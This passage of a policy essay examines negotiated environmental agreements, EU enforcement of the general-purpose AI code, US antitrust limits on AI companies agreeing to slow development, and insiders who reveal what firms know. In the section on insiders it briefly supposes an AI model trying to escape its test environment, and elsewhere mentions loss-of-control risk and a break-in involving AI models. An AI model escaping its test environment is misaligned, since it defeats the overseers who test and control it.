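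The government could therefore put pressure on one firm at a time without passing a new law. But under most German agreements, the threatened law would have applied to the whole industry, including firms that had done their part.

Permits are a weak threat if nobody enforces them. Dutch enforcement was lax in the 1980s, when officials often preferred to keep talking to offenders. In the early 1990s, better funding and coordination led to a growing number of guilty verdicts while the government was negotiating many of its covenants. The promise of flexibility also took time to become credible, because a few licensing authorities at first refused to relax their procedures.

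According to Bressers and colleagues, the more successful covenants differed from the rest mainly in the attitudes of decision-makers in the firms and in how much the parties focused on keeping costs down. An ambitious target possibly helped too. The threat of regulation is not on this list, but it may still have mattered. Firms in every sector needed permits, and a factor present almost everywhere cannot explain why one covenant did better than another.

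The finding about attitudes also needs some caution, because a successful covenant may itself make managers more enthusiastic. According to *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements* (2005), the research grew out of an evaluation that the Dutch environment ministry commissioned in 2002 and 2003. The government was therefore paying for an assessment of its own policy.

### What firms get from a binding agreement

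Legal force makes an agreement harder to drop, so firms are slower to sign it. *New ways of governing environmental pollution from business* (Bracke, 2008) covers twenty years of agreements in Belgium. Belgian authorities concluded twelve between 1988 and 1992. Most were three or four pages long, with vague targets and hardly any sanctions. In 1994 Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region, passed a decree that turned such agreements into formal contracts. Critics called it too strict, and no industry signed an agreement under the new rules for several years.

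Firms started signing agreements again when a different law gave them a reason to. Flanders had made producers legally responsible for taking back waste such as batteries, tyres and old cars, and an agreement let an industry decide how to organise this. Without such a law, industry was no longer willing to sign. The newer agreements also changed more, by moving the cost and organisation of waste collection from public authorities to producers. The earlier ones had mostly secured or sped up what firms were already doing.

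The early agreements depended heavily on whichever minister was in office. A permanent waste agency handled the later ones and kept up long-term relations with the industries concerned, which also gave the agreements some protection from changes of government.

### Twelve agreements compared

A book edited by De Clercq (2002) compares twelve European agreements, two each from Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Bracke's thesis includes the statistical results. Two specialists in each country scored their agreements from 1 to 5 on eleven statements about whether firms kept to the agreement, whether it improved on business as usual at a reasonable cost, and whether the parties learned from it and came to trust each other. Colleagues from another country checked the scores. The researchers scored five possible causes of success in the same way.

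| Possible cause of success | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Clear and complete terms | 0.84 |
| Threat of a severe alternative | 0.67 |
| An industry able to act as one | 0.61 |
| Pressure from consumers | 0.14 |
| A tradition of consensus in policymaking | 0.06 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the agreements come in exactly the same order on both scores, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With twelve cases, the researchers counted any correlation above 0.587 as statistically significant.

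The individual cases fit the theory fairly well. The four agreements that faced a very strong threat all did rather well: the Dutch and Belgian ones on power-station emissions, a Belgian one on batteries and an Italian one on petrol quality. A French agreement on CFCs and a regional Italian one in Vicenza faced the weakest threat and did worse than average. Some other agreements succeeded without much of a threat, so a threat seems to be helpful but not essential.

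These numbers should be treated with caution, because the same specialists scored both the causes and the results, and they already knew how each agreement had turned out. The scoring method also partly explains the highest correlation, since an agreement scored higher on its terms if its target was a meaningful improvement, and higher on performance if it achieved one. Finally, a stricter cut-off for statistical significance is sensible when testing five causes at once, and the figure for the threat would probably not meet it.

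Still, the result agrees with the theory, and Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several other researchers who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them. The weak result for consensus is more surprising, since admirers of the Dutch system often credit its cooperative culture.

### Whether a government can keep its side of the bargain

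Before firms commit money to an agreement, they have to believe that the government will legislate if they fail and leave the agreement alone if they succeed. Delmas and Terlaak argue that both depend on how a country divides political power.

In the United States, neither the threat of legislation nor the promise of leniency is very credible. A president who threatens industry with a law needs Congress to pass it, and the other party often controls Congress. The promise of leniency is just as doubtful, because states have their own rules and citizens can challenge an agreement in court.

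In the late 1990s the United States had about 40 voluntary environmental agreements, but Project XL was the only major programme in which firms and the regulator negotiated the terms. It offered individual plants more flexible rules if they went beyond the legal standards. Firms could not be sure that the Environmental Protection Agency had the authority to relax standards that Congress had set. The agency brought citizens' groups into the talks to avoid lawsuits, but this could prolong the talks until they cost firms more than the flexibility was worth. Negotiations with the paint industry over fumes from coatings began in 1994 but failed because the manufacturers were too different to agree on one target.

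In Germany, France and the Netherlands, the government normally has a majority in parliament, so industry has reason to take its threats to legislate seriously. The Dutch also consult environmental groups while negotiating an agreement, so those groups have less reason to attack it afterwards.

This theory explains why some countries conclude more agreements than others, though not perfectly. Delmas and Terlaak rate France as more favourable to negotiated agreements than Germany, yet their figures show about 20 negotiated agreements in France and about 90 voluntary agreements in Germany, most of them negotiated. The theory is less informative about whether agreements achieve anything. German ministers could credibly promise not to legislate, and they often did so in exchange for undemanding targets.

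### The European code for AI

Like the later Flemish agreements, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a law that already exists. General-purpose models are versatile models that power chatbots, AI agents and many other products. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code gives companies an agreed way to show that they are meeting these duties.

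Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused altogether. Meta would have been a free rider in a purely voluntary agreement, but the law gives it the same duties as its rivals, so it has only turned down one way of proving that it meets them. The Commission also had less need to soften the code to win over the most reluctant company, since the law would apply to that company anyway.

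Now that the law exists, p in the formula becomes the chance that the Commission will enforce it. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

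For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If the company sees a 10% chance of paying that much, the expected fine is €150 million, so its estimate of that chance matters as much as the size of the fine. It could also lose European customers. A company with strong commercial reasons to release a model quickly might still accept these risks.

The year without enforcement gives some idea of how well the duties work on their own. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had still neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance. A second set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients,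 but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers.

These requests show that the office is willing to use its new powers, although requesting information is much easier than taking a popular model off the market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first request to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, while Mondaq gives 29 August. A provider risks a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate.

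American pressure makes the harder steps more doubtful. Soares reports that after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. The fine is evidence that the Commission will punish large American firms, but Trump's reaction shows that further fines might harm Europe's trade or diplomacy.

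Before August, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, said the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the break-in at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI, whose models were responsible, had signed the code.

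The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which is also backed by a legal duty.

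The Commission can keep a model out of the European market, but a company that trains its models in the United States could still sell an unapproved one elsewhere or use it for its own research. The code is therefore better suited to making companies test and document models than to slowing AI development.

### The weak federal threat in the United States

The US government could do more to slow the leading American companies, but in 2026 it gave them little reason to expect a demanding law. Trump rejected a slowdown, the September accord has no penalties, and an attempt to pass a bill requiring review of advanced AI models failed in the Senate on 29 September.

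If companies put the chance of a strict federal law at about 10%, the model predicts that they will agree only to fairly cheap measures. Their promises to the government fit that prediction. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last only until regulation replaced them. Congress has passed no such regulation, so companies have never had to compare those promises with the cost of a mandate.

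A new Congress meets in January 2027 and could take up the review bill again. Trump could veto it until January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Another serious accident might quickly change the bill's chances. Soares reports that after the July break-in, some lawmakers proposed that developers add a way to shut down their models in the face of severe risks. Companies that fear an accident could lead to a law have a reason to behave better now, but also a reason to do just enough to make a law look unnecessary.

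The speed of AI development weakens the threat further. Suppose a firm sees a 40% chance of a law that would take effect in three years, and a 20% chance each year that someone wins the race. The chance that the law takes effect before anyone wins is 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 20%. In the earlier example, this lowers the most the firm would accept from 7.7 units to 5.5. Laws often take longer than three years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

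Segerson and Miceli's model treats regulation only as a cost to firms, which is reasonable for a firm that has to install filters on its chimneys. But some AI companies may not see a law as a threat, because a company that would like to slow down and fears that its rivals won't could gain from a law that binds them all. Amodei has asked for government support partly for this reason. The threat of a law therefore matters mainly for companies that would rather keep racing, and they also have the most reason to lobby against it.

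States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. These laws make some of the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, so companies can no longer abandon them without consequence. But the laws leave much of the content of the frameworks to developers, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

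State laws could still give the federal government more leverage with AI companies, which dislike following different rules in different states and might accept demanding federal terms in return for a single national standard. Trump gave away some of this leverage in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court without asking the companies for anything in exchange. Developers still have to comply with those laws unless a court or Congress overrides them, because the order cannot do so by itself.

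## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Governments that want rival companies to hold back together also enforce laws against it. If all the makers of a product agree to sell less of it or improve it more slowly, their customers lose out, whether the motive is profit or safety. An agreement among AI companies to slow down together may do more for safety than any other agreement, but it is also the most likely to be illegal.

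### Why a good motive may not help

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also covers only agreements between separate firms, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

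Courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable in two ways. Under the rule of reason, they look at the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement without hearing any justification, because agreements of its type nearly always do harm. Price fixing is illegal per se, and so is an agreement among competitors simply to limit output.

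Legal researcher Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an output limit, because the companies would be agreeing on when not to bring products to market. The companies could reply that they were still meeting all demand for their existing models, but it is uncertain whether that would persuade a court.

A worthy cause is no defence to a per se charge. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give defendants better lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se.

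Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and so to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a court could not consider an argument that it was bad for one industry.

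Under the ruling, firms can still defend cooperation that makes competition work better, for instance by giving customers reliable information about which products are safe. AI companies that develop a common test could honestly make this argument. Companies that agree to a pause would find it much harder, because their real argument is that racing is dangerous, which is close to what the engineers said. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but he would not expect a company's lawyers to rely on that.

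The financial risk is large even if the companies would probably win. Customers who prove a violation can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a joint pause had cost customers $1 billion, the signatories would owe $3 billion, and customers could demand the whole sum from any one of them. The case could also take years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of such lawsuits may deter companies even from plainly beneficial cooperation.

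### Two agreements among carmakers

Competition authorities have reasons to distrust agreements that claim a public purpose. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint programme on air pollution. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would fit a new device before the others did.

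The government's evidence included an episode in California, where the carmakers had told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers then found they could fit their own to 1966 models. The companies settled the case in autumn 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls.

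In the European case, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more nitrogen oxide, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The case ended with a clear finding that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each then knew the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

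In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or market division.

The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had done together. It accepted their common design for the opening through which drivers refill the tank, their talks on quality standards for the liquid, and their joint work on dosing software, none of which stopped any company from making a cleaner car.

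People who favour an agreement among AI companies worry that competition pushes the companies to cut corners. Competition could have pushed the carmakers to do better, and their agreement removed that pressure. An agreement that sets a minimum, which any firm may exceed, is therefore easier to defend than one that sets a maximum. A minimum standard of testing for AI models, for example, would leave companies free to test more. A limit on the pace of AI progress is harder to classify, because it sets a minimum for caution but also a maximum for the abilities that customers pay for.

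### Which kinds of AI cooperation are risky

How much legal risk companies run depends on how closely the subject of their agreement touches the things they compete on.

| Subject of the agreement | Example | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threat data | Warning rivals of a new way to attack a model | Low if companies leave out prices, customers and plans |
| Common tests | Checking one another's models for dangerous abilities | Fairly low, but higher for unreleased models |
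| Common release conditions | No release until a model passes an agreed test | Moderate to high, depending on who sets and applies the test |
| Limits on compute or pace | A joint cap on training, or a joint pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Sharing threat data resembles what companies already do in cybersecurity. But it can affect competition, because information that protects models from theft may also help established companies keep a competitor out. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would not comment on that case but said his team monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

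Companies have also started to test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, but they mostly tested models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why. The companies may equally have wanted to keep unreleased work secret from a competitor.

Shared release conditions raise a harder problem, because whoever sets the test can affect when a rival's product reaches customers. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a safety threshold can keep out competitive models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose three leading companies design a test that costs $50 million to run. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. The test could shut the smaller company out even if the leaders chose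 it for good reasons.

Limits on pace carry the most legal risk, though how much depends on their design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger and models meet a set safety threshold.

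If each company decides for itself whether to stop work, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that anyone will stop. If the companies sign a contract with one another, they risk having it treated as illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend but still legally risky, because one company's failed test would stop work at another.

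Duties to notify, outside checks and penalties help a pause hold by making cheating less attractive, but they are also strong evidence that the companies have an agreement. A vague understanding is harder to prosecute but much easier to break.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that might raise competition law problems. The company commits to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that a promise merely to stop competing would be unilateral. Assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, which would turn the promise into an agreement between competitors. However, the charter's terms are so vague that OpenAI may never have to keep the promise.

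### How companies can reduce the legal risk

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Some routes protect companies more than others, and the easiest to obtain do little for a joint pause.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and testing by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason. Companies that register their venture with the government also owe only actual losses if they are found liable, so damages in the earlier example would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow fixed-term limits that are subject to review and tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability.

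Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. A review suits a detailed plan better than a general one. It can be quick. During the pandemic in 2020, the antitrust agencies promised answers within seven days for joint public health projects. A favourable answer does not stop customers or state governments from suing, though it might carry some weight with a judge.

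General guidance reaches more companies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Their statement concerned technical details such as attack signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq suggests a similar approach for AI companies that want to share incident reports and model weaknesses. This approach would not cover talks about training investment or release dates.

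Guidance is also easy to withdraw. The agencies published broad guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal and later said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

A direct legal order offers stronger protection, because companies that stopped development at a threshold set by statute would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Informal encouragement offers much less. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity just because federal officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it. That ruling matters for the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to NDTV Profit. The president's support makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings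 less likely but does not change the Sherman Act.

The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under approved terms. Federal emergency officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for an agreement to slow AI development, officials would have to argue that slowing down serves national defence, which would be difficult while the president talks of winning a race.

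Finally, Congress can pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for sharing cyber threat information. An exemption protects companies from private lawsuits as well as from the government. A new administration cannot cancel it by itself, which would also make a badly written exemption hard to correct.

Companies do not need any of these protections to ask for a law. American courts protect joint lobbying even for laws that would restrict competition. Rival AI companies can therefore campaign together for a mandatory slowdown that they might not be allowed to agree to among themselves.

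### The European exception for public benefits

European law is more open to weighing benefits against lost competition. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows one that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit;
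- it does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. Even an agreement to withdraw products can qualify, as one did in 1999 between manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing-machine sales. They had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers still competed on price and other features.

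The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. It lets companies count benefits to society at large, but only if the product's customers largely overlap with the people who benefit, and the customers' share of the benefits makes up for what they lose. An agreement that makes drivers pay more for cleaner fuel could qualify, because drivers also breathe the cleaner air.

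The guidelines also describe when a common standard is unlikely to raise concerns. The process must be open to all competitors, nobody may be forced to join, and members must remain free to set themselves higher standards. Members may exchange only the sensitive information needed for the standard, and outsiders must have access to the result. Either the members' combined market share must be no more than 20%, or the standard must not cause a significant rise in price or fall in quality. A common AI safety test could probably meet these conditions if the Commission accepted AI safety as a form of sustainability. The guidelines define sustainability broadly but do not mention AI.

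A joint pause would be much harder to justify. Suppose it cost the average customer €100 in delayed improvements, and the feared disaster would cost that customer €50,000. The pause would have to lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points to make up for the loss. Nobody can currently measure such a small change in the risk of an event that has never happened. The companies would also have to show that no milder measure would be enough. European officials might not be sympathetic either, since the EU's antitrust chief said in 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

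### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

Amodei brought these questions into public debate with his September essay. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pacing "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and named government mediation and antitrust waivers as possibilities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The Indian Express reported that he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

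OpenAI disagreed that companies needed a waiver. Three days after the essay, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that they could talk about safety without one. He compared this to how airlines help one another with safety. The two companies may have disagreed less than it seemed. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which are often lawful, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate how fast they develop AI, which may not be lawful.

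Ferguson objected to the request that same day, saying he was giving his personal opinion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that it would create a lasting barrier against competitors. He said companies that ask for both new rules and permission to coordinate are seeking protection from new entrants, and that everyone should be deeply suspicious.

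The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting, and that none had asked for one. His department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the request as broad, although Amodei had originally asked for a narrow exemption.

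Two enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Their argument works well for defects that a company can fix in its own model, but it does less to answer Amodei's concern that a company that takes longer over safety will fall behind those that don't.

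Smaller rivals feared that the leaders would write rules to suit themselves. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. He recalled that in 1975 the US financial regulator gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. He also cited a 1985 European exemption for carmakers, who had argued that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and repair. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, as Anthropic does in its own.

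Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, were equally hostile to an exemption. They call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Members of Congress also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

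### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The fullest version of the charge appears in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article from October. It argues that pacing would let the leading companies, several of which lose money, cut their enormous spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them, and that new rules would burden small companies and developers of open models. The article also says that American railway cartels lobbied for rates to be published because this made it easy to catch a member that secretly undercut the others. It argues that Amodei's plan for outsiders to verify what each company does has a similar purpose.

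The danger raised by the railway comparison is real, since rivals who can see one another's plans can also coordinate on prices and products. Companies can reduce this danger by giving sensitive information to an independent evaluator, who tells the others only whether each company has complied.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends largely on whom it binds. If only the three leading companies slow down, their competitors get time to catch up. But the leaders keep their lead, and can spend less to defend it, if a law holds every company to the same pace. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore most justified where rules are combined with an exemption. However, a slowdown may have to bind the companies that would complain of being held back in order to be effective.

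Amodei's concern may still be sincere, since a company can believe that a rule is necessary and also profit from it. A waiver could limit the profit by covering only named subjects, expiring after a year or two, and giving smaller developers a say in the standards. It could also leave prices, customers and hiring under ordinary competition law.

### The first lawsuit, and guidance still to come

On 18 September, before the agencies had decided, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal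 risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The consumers who sued face serious obstacles. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough to suggest an agreement, since each may have had its own reasons. Several executives have said that pacing is a good idea, but that is not obviously a commitment to do it. The consumers would also have to show that they lost something, which may be harder because three of the four companies released new models in November. The several weeks of private talks that Lehane mentioned might be stronger evidence of an agreement, depending on what the companies discussed.

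Even if the case fails, it may have an effect, because it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the public statements of willingness that help rivals trust one another. A public invitation can be risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war. Amodei is in a better position than Valassis was, because he addressed his proposal partly to the government.

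Better guidance would help companies decide what they can safely discuss. In February 2026 the agencies began work on replacing the 2000 guidelines, and they took comments until May. In November most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt business reviews. One warned that weighing safety against lost competition might itself conflict with the *Professional Engineers* ruling, so the agencies may not be free to promise what AI companies want.

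The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but it deals with misconduct by corporations that use the technology. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. For companies considering a joint slowdown, a business review of a specific plan remains the quickest way to learn how the department would respond.

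## How insiders help others test what firms claim

Even a lawful agreement backed by a credible threat may not require firms to do anything new. Firms usually know far more than the other side about their own costs, options and hazards, so they can offer to do what they already planned and present it as a sacrifice. Insiders (people with first-hand knowledge, such as employees, former employees and industry engineers) can help the other side find out what is possible.

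### What the other side cannot see

Suppose a government asks a firm to cut pollution, and the firm would pay up to 50 to avoid a threatened law. Depending on the firm's equipment, its costs are either low (10 for a cut of 10 units and 20 for a cut of 20) or high (40 and 80 for the same cuts). The firm knows which case is true, but the government thinks the two are equally likely.

If the government insists on a cut of 20 units, a low-cost firm accepts and a high-cost firm refuses, so the average agreed cut is 10. If it asks for 10 units, both accept, and the average is again 10. A low-cost firm gains by claiming to have high costs, since the smaller cut saves it 10. If an insider could reliably tell the government which firm it faced, the government could ask the low-cost firm for 20 units and the high-cost firm for 10, and the average agreed cut would rise to 15.

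### The British climate change agreements

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get 80% off the tax by accepting a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. The government negotiated 44 agreements with trade associations, each setting a 2010 target for a whole sector and interim targets every two years. Further agreements divided each sector's target among its plants.

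Officials did not know how much it would cost each firm to save energy. A firm that revealed it could do so cheaply could expect a tougher target, as Martin, de Preux and Wagner point out in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (2014). The government may also have been reluctant to set tough targets for fear of making British industry less competitive.

Industry met the targets early. By the end of 2002, the sectors reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, against a 2010 target of 2.5 million. A steep fall in steel production explains a good part of this, but savings were still about 3 million tonnes without steel and three other sectors that had absolute limits. Compliance rose from 88% of participants in the first period to 99% in the third.

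The rules made it easier for participants to keep the tax discount. Each sector could choose its own starting year, and more than two thirds chose one before 2000, which let them count savings from before the agreements existed. A participant that missed its own target still kept the discount if its sector as a whole met its target. About 250 participants benefited from this in 2004.

It is less clear how much the targets required beyond what would have happened anyway. On average, they required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected a 4.8% improvement without them, in which case they would have added 6.2 percentage points. But another forecast put the improvement across British industry at 9.5% without the targets, and one that included the effect of the tax put it at 11.5%, slightly more than the targets required.

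Ekins and Etheridge (2006), in *The environmental and economic impacts of the UK climate change agreements*, concluded that the targets were not stringent. But they thought the tax and the agreements together had saved more carbon than the full tax alone would have, because managers who had to measure their energy use and compare it with others' had noticed cheap savings they had missed before. If so, the firms themselves also lacked some of the information, and the negotiations helped to produce it.

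Martin and colleagues doubted this, because the result depends on the official savings being real rather than the product of a pessimistic forecast, so they compared actual plants instead. Only plants that emitted certain already regulated pollutants could join an agreement, so some heavy energy users had to pay the full tax for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. For example, makers of glass containers could join, but recyclers of them could not.

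Between 2001 and 2004, the full tax reduced energy intensity and electricity use considerably more than the discounted tax combined with a target. This is better evidence than a forecast, and it suggests that the agreements achieved less than the full tax would have. Martin and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect of the full tax on jobs, revenue or plant closures, though their test could have missed small effects. The government had granted the discount because it feared such harm, and the discount cost it roughly £366 million a year in revenue.

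### Who knows what

Which insider is most useful depends on what the two sides disagree about. If they disagree about a danger, the best witnesses are usually the people who run the tests or read the accident reports. Tobacco companies' scientists, for instance, knew a great deal about the harm from smoking. At an AI company, a safety researcher may know that a model tried to escape its test environment, and whether managers heard about it before releasing the model.

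Other people know a safeguard's drawbacks. An engineer can say how much a filter slows a model, and someone who allocates computing power can say how long a test would delay other work. A safety researcher may know neither figure, and an engineer may know nothing about the danger the filter is meant to prevent.

When a firm claims that something cannot be done, the best witness may be a competitor, supplier or customer that has already done it, and one is enough to refute the claim. Outside suppliers refuted the American carmakers this way in 1964, when California approved the suppliers' exhaust controls. A company can also expose an arrangement it belongs to, as Daimler did with the European carmakers' understanding on diesel exhaust.

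Governments can place evaluators inside companies, or bring together engineers from many firms and ask them specific questions, without waiting for an insider to come forward.

### The Montreal Protocol's technical panels

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Firms used these and related chemicals in refrigerators, foams, inhalers and fire extinguishers, and to clean electronic circuits. Diplomats could not judge for themselves which uses had workable substitutes.

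The treaty requires governments to base later decisions on expert assessments. After a first round of reports in 1989, governments set up a permanent Technology and Economic Assessment Panel in 1990, with committees for the different uses. They nominated the members, who were supposed to give their own expert opinion rather than their government's or employer's. Many were engineers at companies that made or used the chemicals, working alongside academics, officials and consultants.

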